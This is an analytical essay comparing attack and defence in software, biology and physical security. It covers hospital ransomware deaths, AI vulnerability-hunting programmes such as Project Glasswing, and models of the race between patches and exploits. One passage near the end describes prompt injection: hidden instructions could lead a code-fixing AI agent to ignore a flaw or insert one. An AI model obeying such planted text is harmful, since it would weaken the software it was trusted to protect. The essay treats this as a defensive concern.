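Bodies can repair themselves, which gives them one advantage over computers. Most people who caught Covid-19 recovered without treatment and were then partly immune. An infected computer normally stays infected until somebody cleans it, and if nobody fixes the flaw, the same worm can return a minute later. Growing immunity also slows an epidemic for everyone, but relying on it leads to deaths.

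Owners can usually replace damaged buildings and equipment, but a large power transformer, for example, can take two years or more to arrive. Some digital repairs also require new machines, which a backup of the files doesn't supply. After an attack in October 2026, a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).

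### RAND's case that biology favours attackers

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared attack and defence in biology in 2025 and concluded that attackers have a distinct advantage. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises their five comparisons, of which four favour the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop, approve and distribute vaccines and drugs.
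- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, year after year.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified one, and decide when and where to release it.
- An attacker can fail and try again, but one failure by the defenders could lead to a global catastrophe.

Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and shared science, because attackers have to work in secret. RAND expects this advantage to shrink as the technology gets cheaper. A year earlier, RAND (2024) had described an economic imbalance between attack and defence in biotechnology in a report on AI and biological attacks.

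The points about cost, choice and repeated attempts are also common in arguments about hackers, and Turner draws the same parallel, so they can't explain why biology would be harder to defend. The difference is in delivering the fix. If a vaccine dose costs $10 to make and inject, giving two doses to each of 8 billion people would cost $160 billion, while sending a patch to every computer in the world costs very little.

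The fourth point is too strong. Health workers contained SARS even after every attempt to prevent it had failed. A failed attempt can also harm a terrorist much more than a hacker, because a terrorist may catch the disease or attract the police, while a hacker in a friendly country can try another target. The cost comparison also seems to leave out the years of skilled work and the failed attempts behind a usable weapon.

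Other RAND researchers are more hopeful about defence. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) find that physical protection is plausible even against the worst future attacks, which they think could approach the Black Death in severity. They consider three pathogens: one that is lethal and spreads fast, one that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment.

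Against the fast one, they recommend stockpiling reusable masks for essential workers and cleaning the air in essential workplaces at a rate equal to replacing it 2.5 times an hour. In a room where the air mixes well, this removes about 92% of the virus within an hour of an infected person leaving, since e^(−2.5) is about 0.08. They would detect the silent one by analysing genetic material from aircraft waste at ten major airports and from 10,000 volunteers' nasal swabs every day. The third would require sealed shelters and full protective suits, and they are much less sure how well those would work.

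Defenders can use masks and air cleaners without knowing which pathogen an attacker has chosen, so the attacker gains much less from having 1,500 to choose from. This equipment could also allow more time to develop a vaccine. But the study assumes that officials act quickly and that the public mostly complies, which was often untrue during Covid-19. It shows that the equipment could work, but not whether a government would buy enough masks before anyone needed them.

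### Fires and burglars

Fire used to spread much more like an epidemic. The Great Fire of London destroyed about 13,200 houses in four days in 1666, largely because they were wooden and close together. Parliament then required people to rebuild in brick or stone, so each house became a barrier that protected its neighbours. In the United States, deaths from home fires fell from about 5,200 in 1980 to about 2,900 in 2023, even though the population grew by almost half. A smoke alarm costs a few dollars, and it works whether or not anyone else on the street has one.

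These barriers have limits. In January 2025, strong winds carried burning embers over roads and walls around Los Angeles, and the fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. But even fires like these stop when they run out of fuel or reach the sea.

Even when locks are bad, time and the risk of arrest limit how many houses a burglar can rob. A burglar who robs two houses a night would need almost 14 years to rob 10,000. American police solve about one burglary in seven, but the risk accumulates. If a burglar has a one in seven chance of getting caught each time, the chance of getting away with 20 burglaries is (6/7)^20, or about 5%. A ransomware gang in a country that won't arrest its members can attack thousands of companies without running that risk.

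The American burglary rate has fallen by more than 80% since 1980. Better locks and alarms probably contributed, but most other kinds of crime also fell, and a stolen television is worth much less than it was. Local defence works well against burglary and ordinary house fires because each household can protect itself without relying on a stranger's computer in another country.

### When computer failures hurt people

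The best evidence of physical harm from cyberattacks comes from American hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay combined a database of ransomware attacks with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They looked at patients already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack couldn't have affected who was admitted. These patients became 34 to 38% more likely to die in hospital, according to the main result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

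An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. It found 0.8 to 1.2 extra deaths per 100 patients, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison. In the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, the increase was 1.3 to 1.9 per 100. Hospitals lost 44% of their outpatient revenue from scans and other imaging in the first week, which suggests one way patients could be harmed.

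The evidence isn't conclusive, because the smaller estimate in the draft was only marginally significant and the draft showed no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home, or the extra deaths may have been too few to detect in the larger total. The estimate Ciaran Martin cites, of 42 to 67 deaths over six years, also came from an early version, according to Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*. It covers only some Medicare patients, so the true number is probably higher.

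The disruption also spreads to nearby hospitals that were not attacked. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, which an official at the American Hospital Association (2023) called the "ransomware blast radius". *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) cites a 15% increase in emergency visits. The larger Medicare draft found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, but found no increase in deaths there. Spare capacity nearby therefore seems to limit the harm from a local attack.

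Cyberattacks have disrupted care at American hospitals 65 times since 2022, roughly once a month, and hospitals didn't report all of these incidents to the federal government, according to *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026). Paubox, which sells email security to hospitals, points out that most hospitals plan to work on paper for hours or a day, while a real attack can last weeks. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) describes a hospital that also postponed non-urgent care in November before anyone had confirmed an attack.

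#### Power, fuel and access kept for later

An attack on office computers can stop physical machinery without reaching its controls. In May 2021 a ransomware gang broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the intruders might reach the controls. The pipeline stopped for about five days, and panic buying emptied many petrol stations.

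In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also ruined some of the control equipment, so the power companies were still running parts of the grid manually two months later.

In December 2022 somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 customers lost power, a fifth as many as in the Ukraine cyberattack, but some waited four days because crews had to repair or replace damaged equipment. Both attacks fit the general pattern that digital attacks reach more people and physical damage takes longer to repair, though two cases can't establish a rule. A digital attack that destroyed large transformers would combine wide reach with slow repair.

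Attackers can also break in years before they intend to do damage. In February 2024, US agencies said Volt Typhoon, one of the Chinese state groups inside American infrastructure, had kept access to some networks for at least five years. A country that hid explosives in another country's power stations would have to smuggle them in, and any discovery could start a war. Digital access is easier to replace, and it is easier to deny because spies use the same access to steal information.

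### Physical limits on what software can do

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, showed in 2007 how software could destroy heavy equipment. Its engineers repeatedly disconnected a large diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step with it, until the strain wrecked the generator. Steffenson, who manages research on sabotage at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that owners of critical infrastructure can't rely on staying ahead of every intruder.

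The laboratory's method is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. Owners first identify the functions that must not fail and work out which equipment and people deliver them. They then redesign the system so that even an intruder with full control of the computers can't cause the worst failures.

Suppose a water plant adds 20 litres of a caustic chemical an hour, but its pump can deliver 2,000. An intruder who took control of the pump could multiply the dose by a hundred. If engineers install a pump that can't deliver more than 30 litres an hour, the highest possible dose is one and a half times the normal amount, however many flaws the software has.

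The smaller pump limits the worst case, but it doesn't keep intruders out or stop them from switching it off. It also has no equivalent for a bank, where the harm is in the records themselves. Steffenson thinks redesign is becoming cheaper relative to endless spending on monitoring and staff, which is plausible, but gives no figures. Companies also make money from connecting their equipment, so many will be reluctant to give that up for protection they may never need.

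Specialists in digital sabotage rely on pumps and valves to guard against the most dangerous failures. An AI that can find flaws in any program still can't send a command to a valve that has no computer in it. Somebody would have to tamper with it in person and risk arrest. For these functions, the physical parts are easier to defend than the digital ones, contrary to the usual claim.

But digital defenders also gain from this. Most cyberattacks can kill people only through machinery or services they depend on, and engineers can build limits or manual backups into those in advance. A pathogen acts on the body directly, so the nearest equivalents are the masks and air filters that RAND recommends, and most people would still have to breathe unfiltered air at least some of the time. This difference is a stronger reason to rank biology first than Amodei's point that vaccines and treatments reach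 people slowly, because it would remain even if vaccines arrived faster.

The table compares the four properties, with the worst case divided into what has happened and what plausibly could. It leaves out nuclear weapons.

| Property | Software | Pathogens | Conventional physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | minutes for the fastest worms (data) | weeks to months worldwide (data) | usually stays local (data) |
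| Natural barriers | few, so engineers have to add them (judgement) | immunity, and the difficulty of making a weapon (judgement) | distance, scarce materials and the risk of arrest (judgement) |
| Ability to repair | usually days to weeks, but stolen data stays stolen (data) | most Covid-19 patients recovered, but deaths are permanent (data) | months or years for major equipment, and deaths are permanent (data) |
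| Worst case so far | about $10 billion from NotPetya, with few deaths traced to any cyberattack (data) | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years of Covid-19, and far more from older plagues (data) | almost 3,000 deaths in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and millions in wars (data) |
| Plausible worst case | long failures of power and hospitals across a country (judgement) | deaths on the scale of the Black Death (judgement) | thousands of deaths from one attack, or millions if armies fight for years (judgement) |

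## Whether AI can find software flaws until few are left

Nothing protects a browser the way a smaller pump protects a water plant, so browser makers depend on somebody finding the flaws before attackers do. Buterin is optimistic about computer security largely because he hopes AI will let developers find nearly all of these flaws. Others fear that each better AI will find even more.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

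In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Doubling both budgets can change the outcome a great deal, because twice the money can buy far more than twice the protection. For example, a wall along half a border barely slows an army, which can march around the end, while a wall along the whole border might stop it.

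In their model of zero-days, an attacker gains one by finding a flaw that no defender has found. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and the defender's is enough to find D. The expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The "min" terms are there because nobody can find more flaws than exist. The fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other side finds, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none remain.

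If both sides find the same share p, the formula becomes N·p·(1 − p). The table illustrates this for an invented program with 100 flaws.

| Share each side finds | Flaws only attackers hold, on average | Chance that they hold at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | about 99% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 95% | 4.75 | about 99% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When attackers and defenders each find only 5% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly all the flaws they find. The number they can use grows until each side finds half the flaws, then shrinks as defenders find more of the same ones. When each side finds 95%, attackers can use as many flaws as they could at 5%.

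The last column, calculated as 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N, is much worse for defenders. If one flaw is enough to break in, finding 95% of them barely helps, and defenders have to find about 999 in every 1,000 to cut the attackers' chance to one in ten. In a smaller program with 5 flaws instead of 100, the attackers' chance at a 95% find rate is only about 22%, which is another reason to keep the most sensitive code as small as the formally verified seL4 kernel.

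Attackers often need more than one flaw. A browser runs web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker may need one flaw to take over the page, another to escape the sandbox and a third to control the computer. Suppose each of these three layers had 100 flaws, attackers and defenders independently found 99% of them, and defenders fixed the ones they found. Attackers would then have a usable flaw in all three layers about 25% of the time. If both sides found 99.9%, that would fall to less than 0.1%. Several imperfect layers can be much safer than a single layer that has been searched very thoroughly.

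Defenders also do better if they start first. If they find 75 of the 100 flaws while attackers find only 10, attackers will have, on average, 2.5 flaws that defenders missed. If attackers catch up and find 75 as well, that number rises to almost 19. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to a new AI model, though it works only if they use the time to fix what they find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software with missile defence, where more spending by both sides probably keeps helping the attacker, because a ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Software eventually favours defenders only if they can search nearly all of it for flaws and keep up with new code.

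### Searching with the same AI

Two people who read the same program may notice quite different mistakes, but copies of the same AI model will probably notice many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap favours the defender.

Let ρ be the correlation between the two sides' finds, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Attackers then hold N·p·(1 − p)·(1 − ρ) flaws on average. In the invented program, a correlation of 0.8 cuts that average from 25 to 5 when each side finds half the flaws. When each side finds 99%, it cuts the chance that attackers hold at least one flaw from 63% to about 18%.

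Attackers can try to reduce the overlap. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, notes that they already do this with fuzzing, an older method of testing programs with malformed inputs. For many open-source programs, public reports show which parts the fuzzers don't reach, so attackers look there. With AI, they could use a different model from the defenders, or spend heavily on one neglected component.

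Another drawback of a high correlation is that attackers and defenders who use the same model also miss the same flaws. Those flaws stay in the program until someone gets a better model, so defenders need to get each new generation before attackers do.

There is little evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. When people did most of the searching, they probably seldom did. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla that finding flaws therefore did little to disarm attackers, and the best study available in 2019 tended to support this. Separate AI searches have found at least some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap is encouraging for defenders, but a few cases aren't enough to estimate how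 often it happens.

### From sparse to dense searching

Chauvin describes the change AI brings as a move from sparse to dense sampling. Skilled people are scarce and the world has an enormous amount of code, so until recently attackers and defenders could each examine only a little of it. Attackers did well because defenders were usually examining different code. Fuzzing was supposed to fix this, but it takes a lot of work to set up for each program, so it covers many important programs badly. AI can read almost any code with little preparation, so defenders could search most of the world's code for the first time.

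Chauvin's best guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did, because too few are left.

His main reason is that nobody had ever looked for flaws in most of this code, so Mythos found the easy ones. He also thinks flaws are often simple to spot for someone reading the right lines, although writing an exploit can be extremely difficult, and that severe flaws tend to be near the surface. He makes exceptions for weaknesses in encryption protocols, race conditions, and "use-after-free" flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has released. The exceptions may be smaller than he feared, since Claude has found use-after-free flaws in OpenSSL and in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems.

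Even if Chauvin is right, 75% is well short of safety. At that point, attackers with equally good tools would hold almost 19 flaws in the invented program. His estimate is good news mainly because it implies that defenders have passed the worst point and that further searching will now help them.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could also estimate what share of software flaws an AI model has found. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Similarly, a later AI model could search the same code without the fixes for the flaws Mythos found. If Mythos had found 75% of the severe flaws, about 75% of the severe flaws found in an independent second search should already be on Mythos's list. Two similar models would find more of the same flaws, making the list look more complete than it is.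 The published counts don't compare searches this way, so the evidence is less direct.

### Flaws whose number is known

The AI Cyber Challenge avoided the problem of not knowing how many flaws exist by planting its own. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Schneier reports in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they collectively found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, though these were flaws the organisers had recently planted.

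The teams found roughly four fifths of the planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The four-fifths share is one of the few direct measurements of p, and it was already high with models that are now well over a year old. But it combines the results of seven systems, so any one of them would have missed more. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than mistakes that have survived years of review, because organisers have to plant flaws they know how to recognise.

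### What Project Glasswing counted

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives companies and open-source projects that maintain important software access to Mythos, so they can search their own code before models this capable become common. Anthropic reported that the partners found more than ten thousand critical or high-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

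The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Anthropic's partners between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of these flaws as critical or high severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind their figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

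Such totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws were confirmed, how many were severe, and how many could be exploited. A model may report a flaw that doesn't exist. A flaw that someone has confirmed by reproducing it may still do little harm, and even if it is severe, other protections may prevent anyone from building a working exploit for it.

The open-source part of the project shows more of these steps. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for it, here as of 2 November.

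| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models suggested | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach the code. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

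Claude is less accurate about severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* describes a May review of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated critical or high. Of these, 1,587 were real, and reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62% of the 1,752) were severe. If the same share held for all 6,202 candidates that Claude had rated severe by then, about 3,900 would be severe.

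Severity ratings can also be too low, because they usually treat flaws one at a time. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic research model went further in October, building test exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Chrome exploit combined four flaws to run code outside the browser's sandbox. Layers of defense still help, but an AI that can combine flaws makes each remaining flaw more dangerous.

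#### An argument about the totals

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks the project has disappointed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. By 9 November, attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck also contrasts the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes.

Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, so the fair comparison is between fixes and reported flaws. Anthropic counts 629 fixes in total, though its public ledger marks only 217 entries as fixed. The 629 fixes are about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws. This low share suggests that people's time to check and repair flaws is now scarcer than the ability to find them.

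VulnCheck also counts more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September, and treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as one of Anthropic's findings that describes the same bug as another. The duplicates are therefore better evidence of how often Claude finds the same bug again than of how often other people find it.

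Outsiders also cannot see most of what the project does. The 442 are a minimum because the open-source counts leave out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

The low number of exploited flaws is a better point, but it has more than one explanation. Most of the flaws may be useless to attackers, or defenders may have fixed useful ones before attackers could exploit them. Two of 442 is about 0.5%, below the 1.4% that VulnCheck finds for flaws in general, but many of the 442 are very recent. The count has probably gone up since. Kovacs (2026), in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*, reports that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, by late November.

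### Better AI or a bigger budget?

Glasswing's results could reflect a much better model or much more searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, tried to separate the two explanations.

The improvement was clear for building exploits. The review combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months ahead, but even 3 months would be a real improvement.

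The review had no good test of how well models find flaws, because models already scored close to the maximum or the tests measured something else. It looked instead at the number of severe flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free AI use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. AISLE reports that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw in a few suspicious lines is much easier than finding it in a million lines, so this doesn't prove that small models would have done as well on their own.

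Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This is very useful when people have to check each report. A maintainer who can check 20 reports a week learns of 10 real flaws if half the reports are false, but 18 if only one in ten is false.

If money explains most of the results, a criminal gang with an older model could find many of the same flaws by spending more. Keeping the newest models away from such gangs would then help less than Glasswing's supporters hope.

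### Searching the same code again

If flaws are running out, later searches of the same program should find fewer. The best evidence comes from Firefox and curl, and it is mixed.

Mozilla searched Firefox 148 for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. It found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as in version 148, according to Techzine. Someone who guessed after the first search that Opus had found 75% of the flaws would have been badly wrong. That guess would have left only a third as many flaws as Opus found, so the second search couldn't have found ten times as many unless almost all of them were introduced after version 148.

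Chauvin explains such jumps by saying that earlier models had mostly never been used to look for the flaws. Opus had been used here, but possibly much less than Mythos. Mozilla also told Anthropic that Mythos hadn't found any entirely new kinds of flaw, which fits the idea that it mainly searched more thoroughly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best current model has found most of the flaws that exist.

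If the 271 flaws were 75% of the total, about 90 would remain. An attacker with a 2% chance of finding each of those would have an 84% chance of finding at least one, though attacking a modern browser usually takes more than one.

curl is a small program that transfers data over the internet, and huge numbers of other programs use it. People had audited it heavily and searched it with several AI tools before Mythos arrived. Mythos then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

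Anthropic later launched a scanning service that sends findings to open-source projects on request, and curl has published 34 of its reports. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. So the earlier searches missed some flaws, but nobody has yet confirmed a severe one. curl is good evidence that a program can have few severe flaws left, but few people have ever checked most other programs so carefully, so it is weak evidence about them.

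Newer models don't settle the matter either. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But a better general score doesn't show how many severe flaws Mythos Preview left in a particular program. That autumn, researchers also disclosed critical flaws in PHP and a major one in Java, two of the most widely used programming languages. If Mythos Preview had already searched the affected code, these flaws count against Chauvin's estimate. If it hadn't, a lot of essential code still hadn't been searched thoroughly half a year after Glasswing began.

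Chauvin's figure of 70–80% is therefore plausible for some well-studied programs, but the evidence isn't strong enough to apply it to everything Mythos reviewed.

### What 100,000 disclosures reveal

Flaws are not running out in the world's software as a whole, since the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July.

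The pace also rose during the year. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks flaws and attacks, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. CVE.ICU's total had reached 97,664 by 14 November, which implies almost 40,000 more in eleven weeks, or about 16,000 a month. The two sites may count slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large increase.

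A rising total is weak evidence of whether any one program is becoming safer. If AI searches ten times as much code and finds half as many flaws per line, the total still rises fivefold. Part of the longer-term growth also comes from the CVE Program allowing more organisations to issue numbers. Cornelißen also reports that Anthropic's share is 0.5%, so the increase has come almost entirely from other searchers.

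Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that he saw signs the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Unusually many skilled people search Linux for flaws, so it is a likely place for flaws to start running out first. However, patches could also slow because searchers have moved on to other programs.

The most useful measure would be how many severe flaws a fixed amount of searching finds in the same code each month. If that number kept falling as AI models improved, defenders could be fairly confident that few flaws were left.

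### New code, much of it written by AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out new flaws, but programmers add them every day, so defenders can never find them all. The number of flaws settles at the level where people find them as fast as programmers create them.

Suppose a program gains 10 flaws a month, and defenders find and fix 20% of its flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10. Now suppose AI doubles the amount of code, so the program gains 20 flaws a month, but also lets defenders find and fix 80%. The number settles at 25. Faster searching can more than make up for faster coding, but if defenders still found only 20%, the number would rise to 100.

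AI-written code is often insecure. The Hacker News cites tests by the security company Veracode in which AI introduced a security weakness in roughly 44% of coding tasks. Veracode has generally chosen tasks with a well-known way to go wrong, so the figure doesn't measure the share of AI-written programs that are dangerous. It also doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better. But a company that produces five times as much code with AI will probably produce more flaws even if each line is somewhat safer.

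Patches are also new code, and Veracode and the password company 1Password have both shown that AI-written patches can introduce security problems. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier doubts that AI will learn to repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair has to work with the rest of the program, while finding a flaw only requires being right about one mistake.

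Schneier is still fairly optimistic about new software because, much as Buterin argues, developers can use AI to search it for flaws before release. The same tools can help train other models to write safer code. Developers also have the source code, while outsiders often have only the finished product. But Schneier expects AI to become good at finding flaws in that too.

He also expects people to have AI write small programs for a single job and then delete them. An attacker usually can't get a copy of such a program to study, and a flaw in it affects one user instead of millions. But many of these programs will stay in use for years without anybody maintaining them. Somebody who has an AI write a clinic's appointment program may not know it needs a security check.

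Flaws in old software are harder to fix. Many internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial machines have no team to update them, and some can't accept updates. Finding a flaw in one of these devices can leave its owner worse off if attackers learn about it and no one fixes it.

### Subtle flaws and ways round the code

Once AI has removed the obvious mistakes, the ones that remain will be harder to find and more valuable. Schneier expects attackers to look for flaws that nobody else can find, as large intelligence agencies already do. Attackers might use such a flaw rarely to avoid discovery, or use it on as many victims as possible before a patch appears.

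Making flaws scarce would weaken ordinary criminals but leave the strongest attackers dangerous. If the cost of finding a new flaw in a phone rose from $50,000 to $5 million, most gangs would have to give up, but a government that wanted a particular person's messages might still pay. Average security would improve a lot without much change in the worst case.

AI can find some mistakes in a program's design. Anthropic's published list includes a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let a stranger skip the login and gain an administrator's powers, and several in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge proof of identity. A model can find these by reading the code because it is obvious what a login or a signature check is for. Buterin's exception still applies where the purpose is less obvious, for example if a bank's refund rules are more generous than the bank realised.

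Attackers can also deceive users or steal their credentials, as the ChainDrop worm did, without exploiting a flaw in the software. Better code could therefore push more criminals towards fraud and theft. Schneier suggests that defensive AI could monitor accounts for unusual behaviour, but he isn't sure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

Attackers can also target the defenders' own AI. They can hide instructions in text that a model reads, a method called prompt injection, and nobody yet knows how to prevent it reliably. If a company lets an AI agent search its code, write patches and install them without review, an attacker who misleads the agent could make it ignore a flaw or add one. Having a person approve patches reduces this risk but makes repairs slower.

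## Whether fixes reach users before attackers do

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the affected machines are running a fix. Attackers can work out the flaw from the published fix, so users need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. A stranger worked out Parcelbook's flaw this way five days after its patch came out. Until recently, this required scarce expertise and usually took several weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

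A good search for flaws can therefore leave some people worse off for a while. Chauvin expects AI searches to favour defenders in the long run but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because each patch for a flaw that defenders find in existing software also makes the flaw public. Suppose an operating system has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would have found two of them this year. Defenders find and patch 750, and attackers turn 40% of the patches into exploits, which gives them 300 instead of two. A computer that updates within a day is soon much safer than it was before the search, but one that never updates stays open to all 300.

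Developers avoid this problem if they find the flaws before release. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines which kinds of search tool make that possible. It models the rate of discovery as C·t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly the rate falls. For simple fuzzing, α is about 3, so the tool soon finds everything it can, and a faster version could finish before release. For groups of people hunting bugs for rewards, α is only about 0.4, and discoveries continue for years. Lohn and Jackson worry that a tool as creative as those people would keep finding flaws in programs already in use, and each fix would then have to reach users before attackers exploited the flaw.

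### A model of the race

Lohn and Jackson also model the race itself. The equations are in a technical companion, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), and concern flaws that become public before a fix exists, which are about a fifth of the total. Defenders have to write a patch and install it, while attackers have to write an exploit. Each step has a curve fitted to past records:

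- share of flaws with a patch, t days after the flaw becomes public: 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)
- share of machines with the patch installed, t days after it comes out: 1 − e^(−t/144)
- share of flaws with an exploit, t days after the flaw becomes public: 0.135 · t^0.349 · e^(−0.00079t)

By these curves, half the patches exist after about 10 days and half the exploits after about 50, but half the machines still lack a patch 100 days after its release.

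Attackers can break into a machine if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists. On day 55, about 78% of machines lack the patch and 52% of flaws have an exploit, so attackers can break into about 41% of machines through a typical flaw. The share peaks that day and is still 8.5% after a year. The table shows how speeding up some of the steps would change the share after 100 days, calculated with the same equations.

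| What changes | Machines attackers can exploit after 100 days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both sides write instantly | 50% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly, and owners install five times as fast | 15% |

Writing patches faster makes little difference because installing them takes so much longer, so faster installation helps far more. Lohn and Jackson describe its effect as a 400% decrease, which is impossible, but their equations give a fall to about a quarter of the original level. If AI speeds up the writing of patches and exploits equally, attackers benefit more because they no longer have to wait for exploits, while machine owners still have to wait for patches to be installed.

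The model is deliberately simple. Its installation curve comes largely from a study published in 2015, and automatic updates have since become more common. It also gives all machines the same chance of being patched each day. In practice, many update within days and some never do, so the real figure after a year could be worse even if the average has improved. The model excludes zero-days, for which attackers have an exploit before a fix is available.

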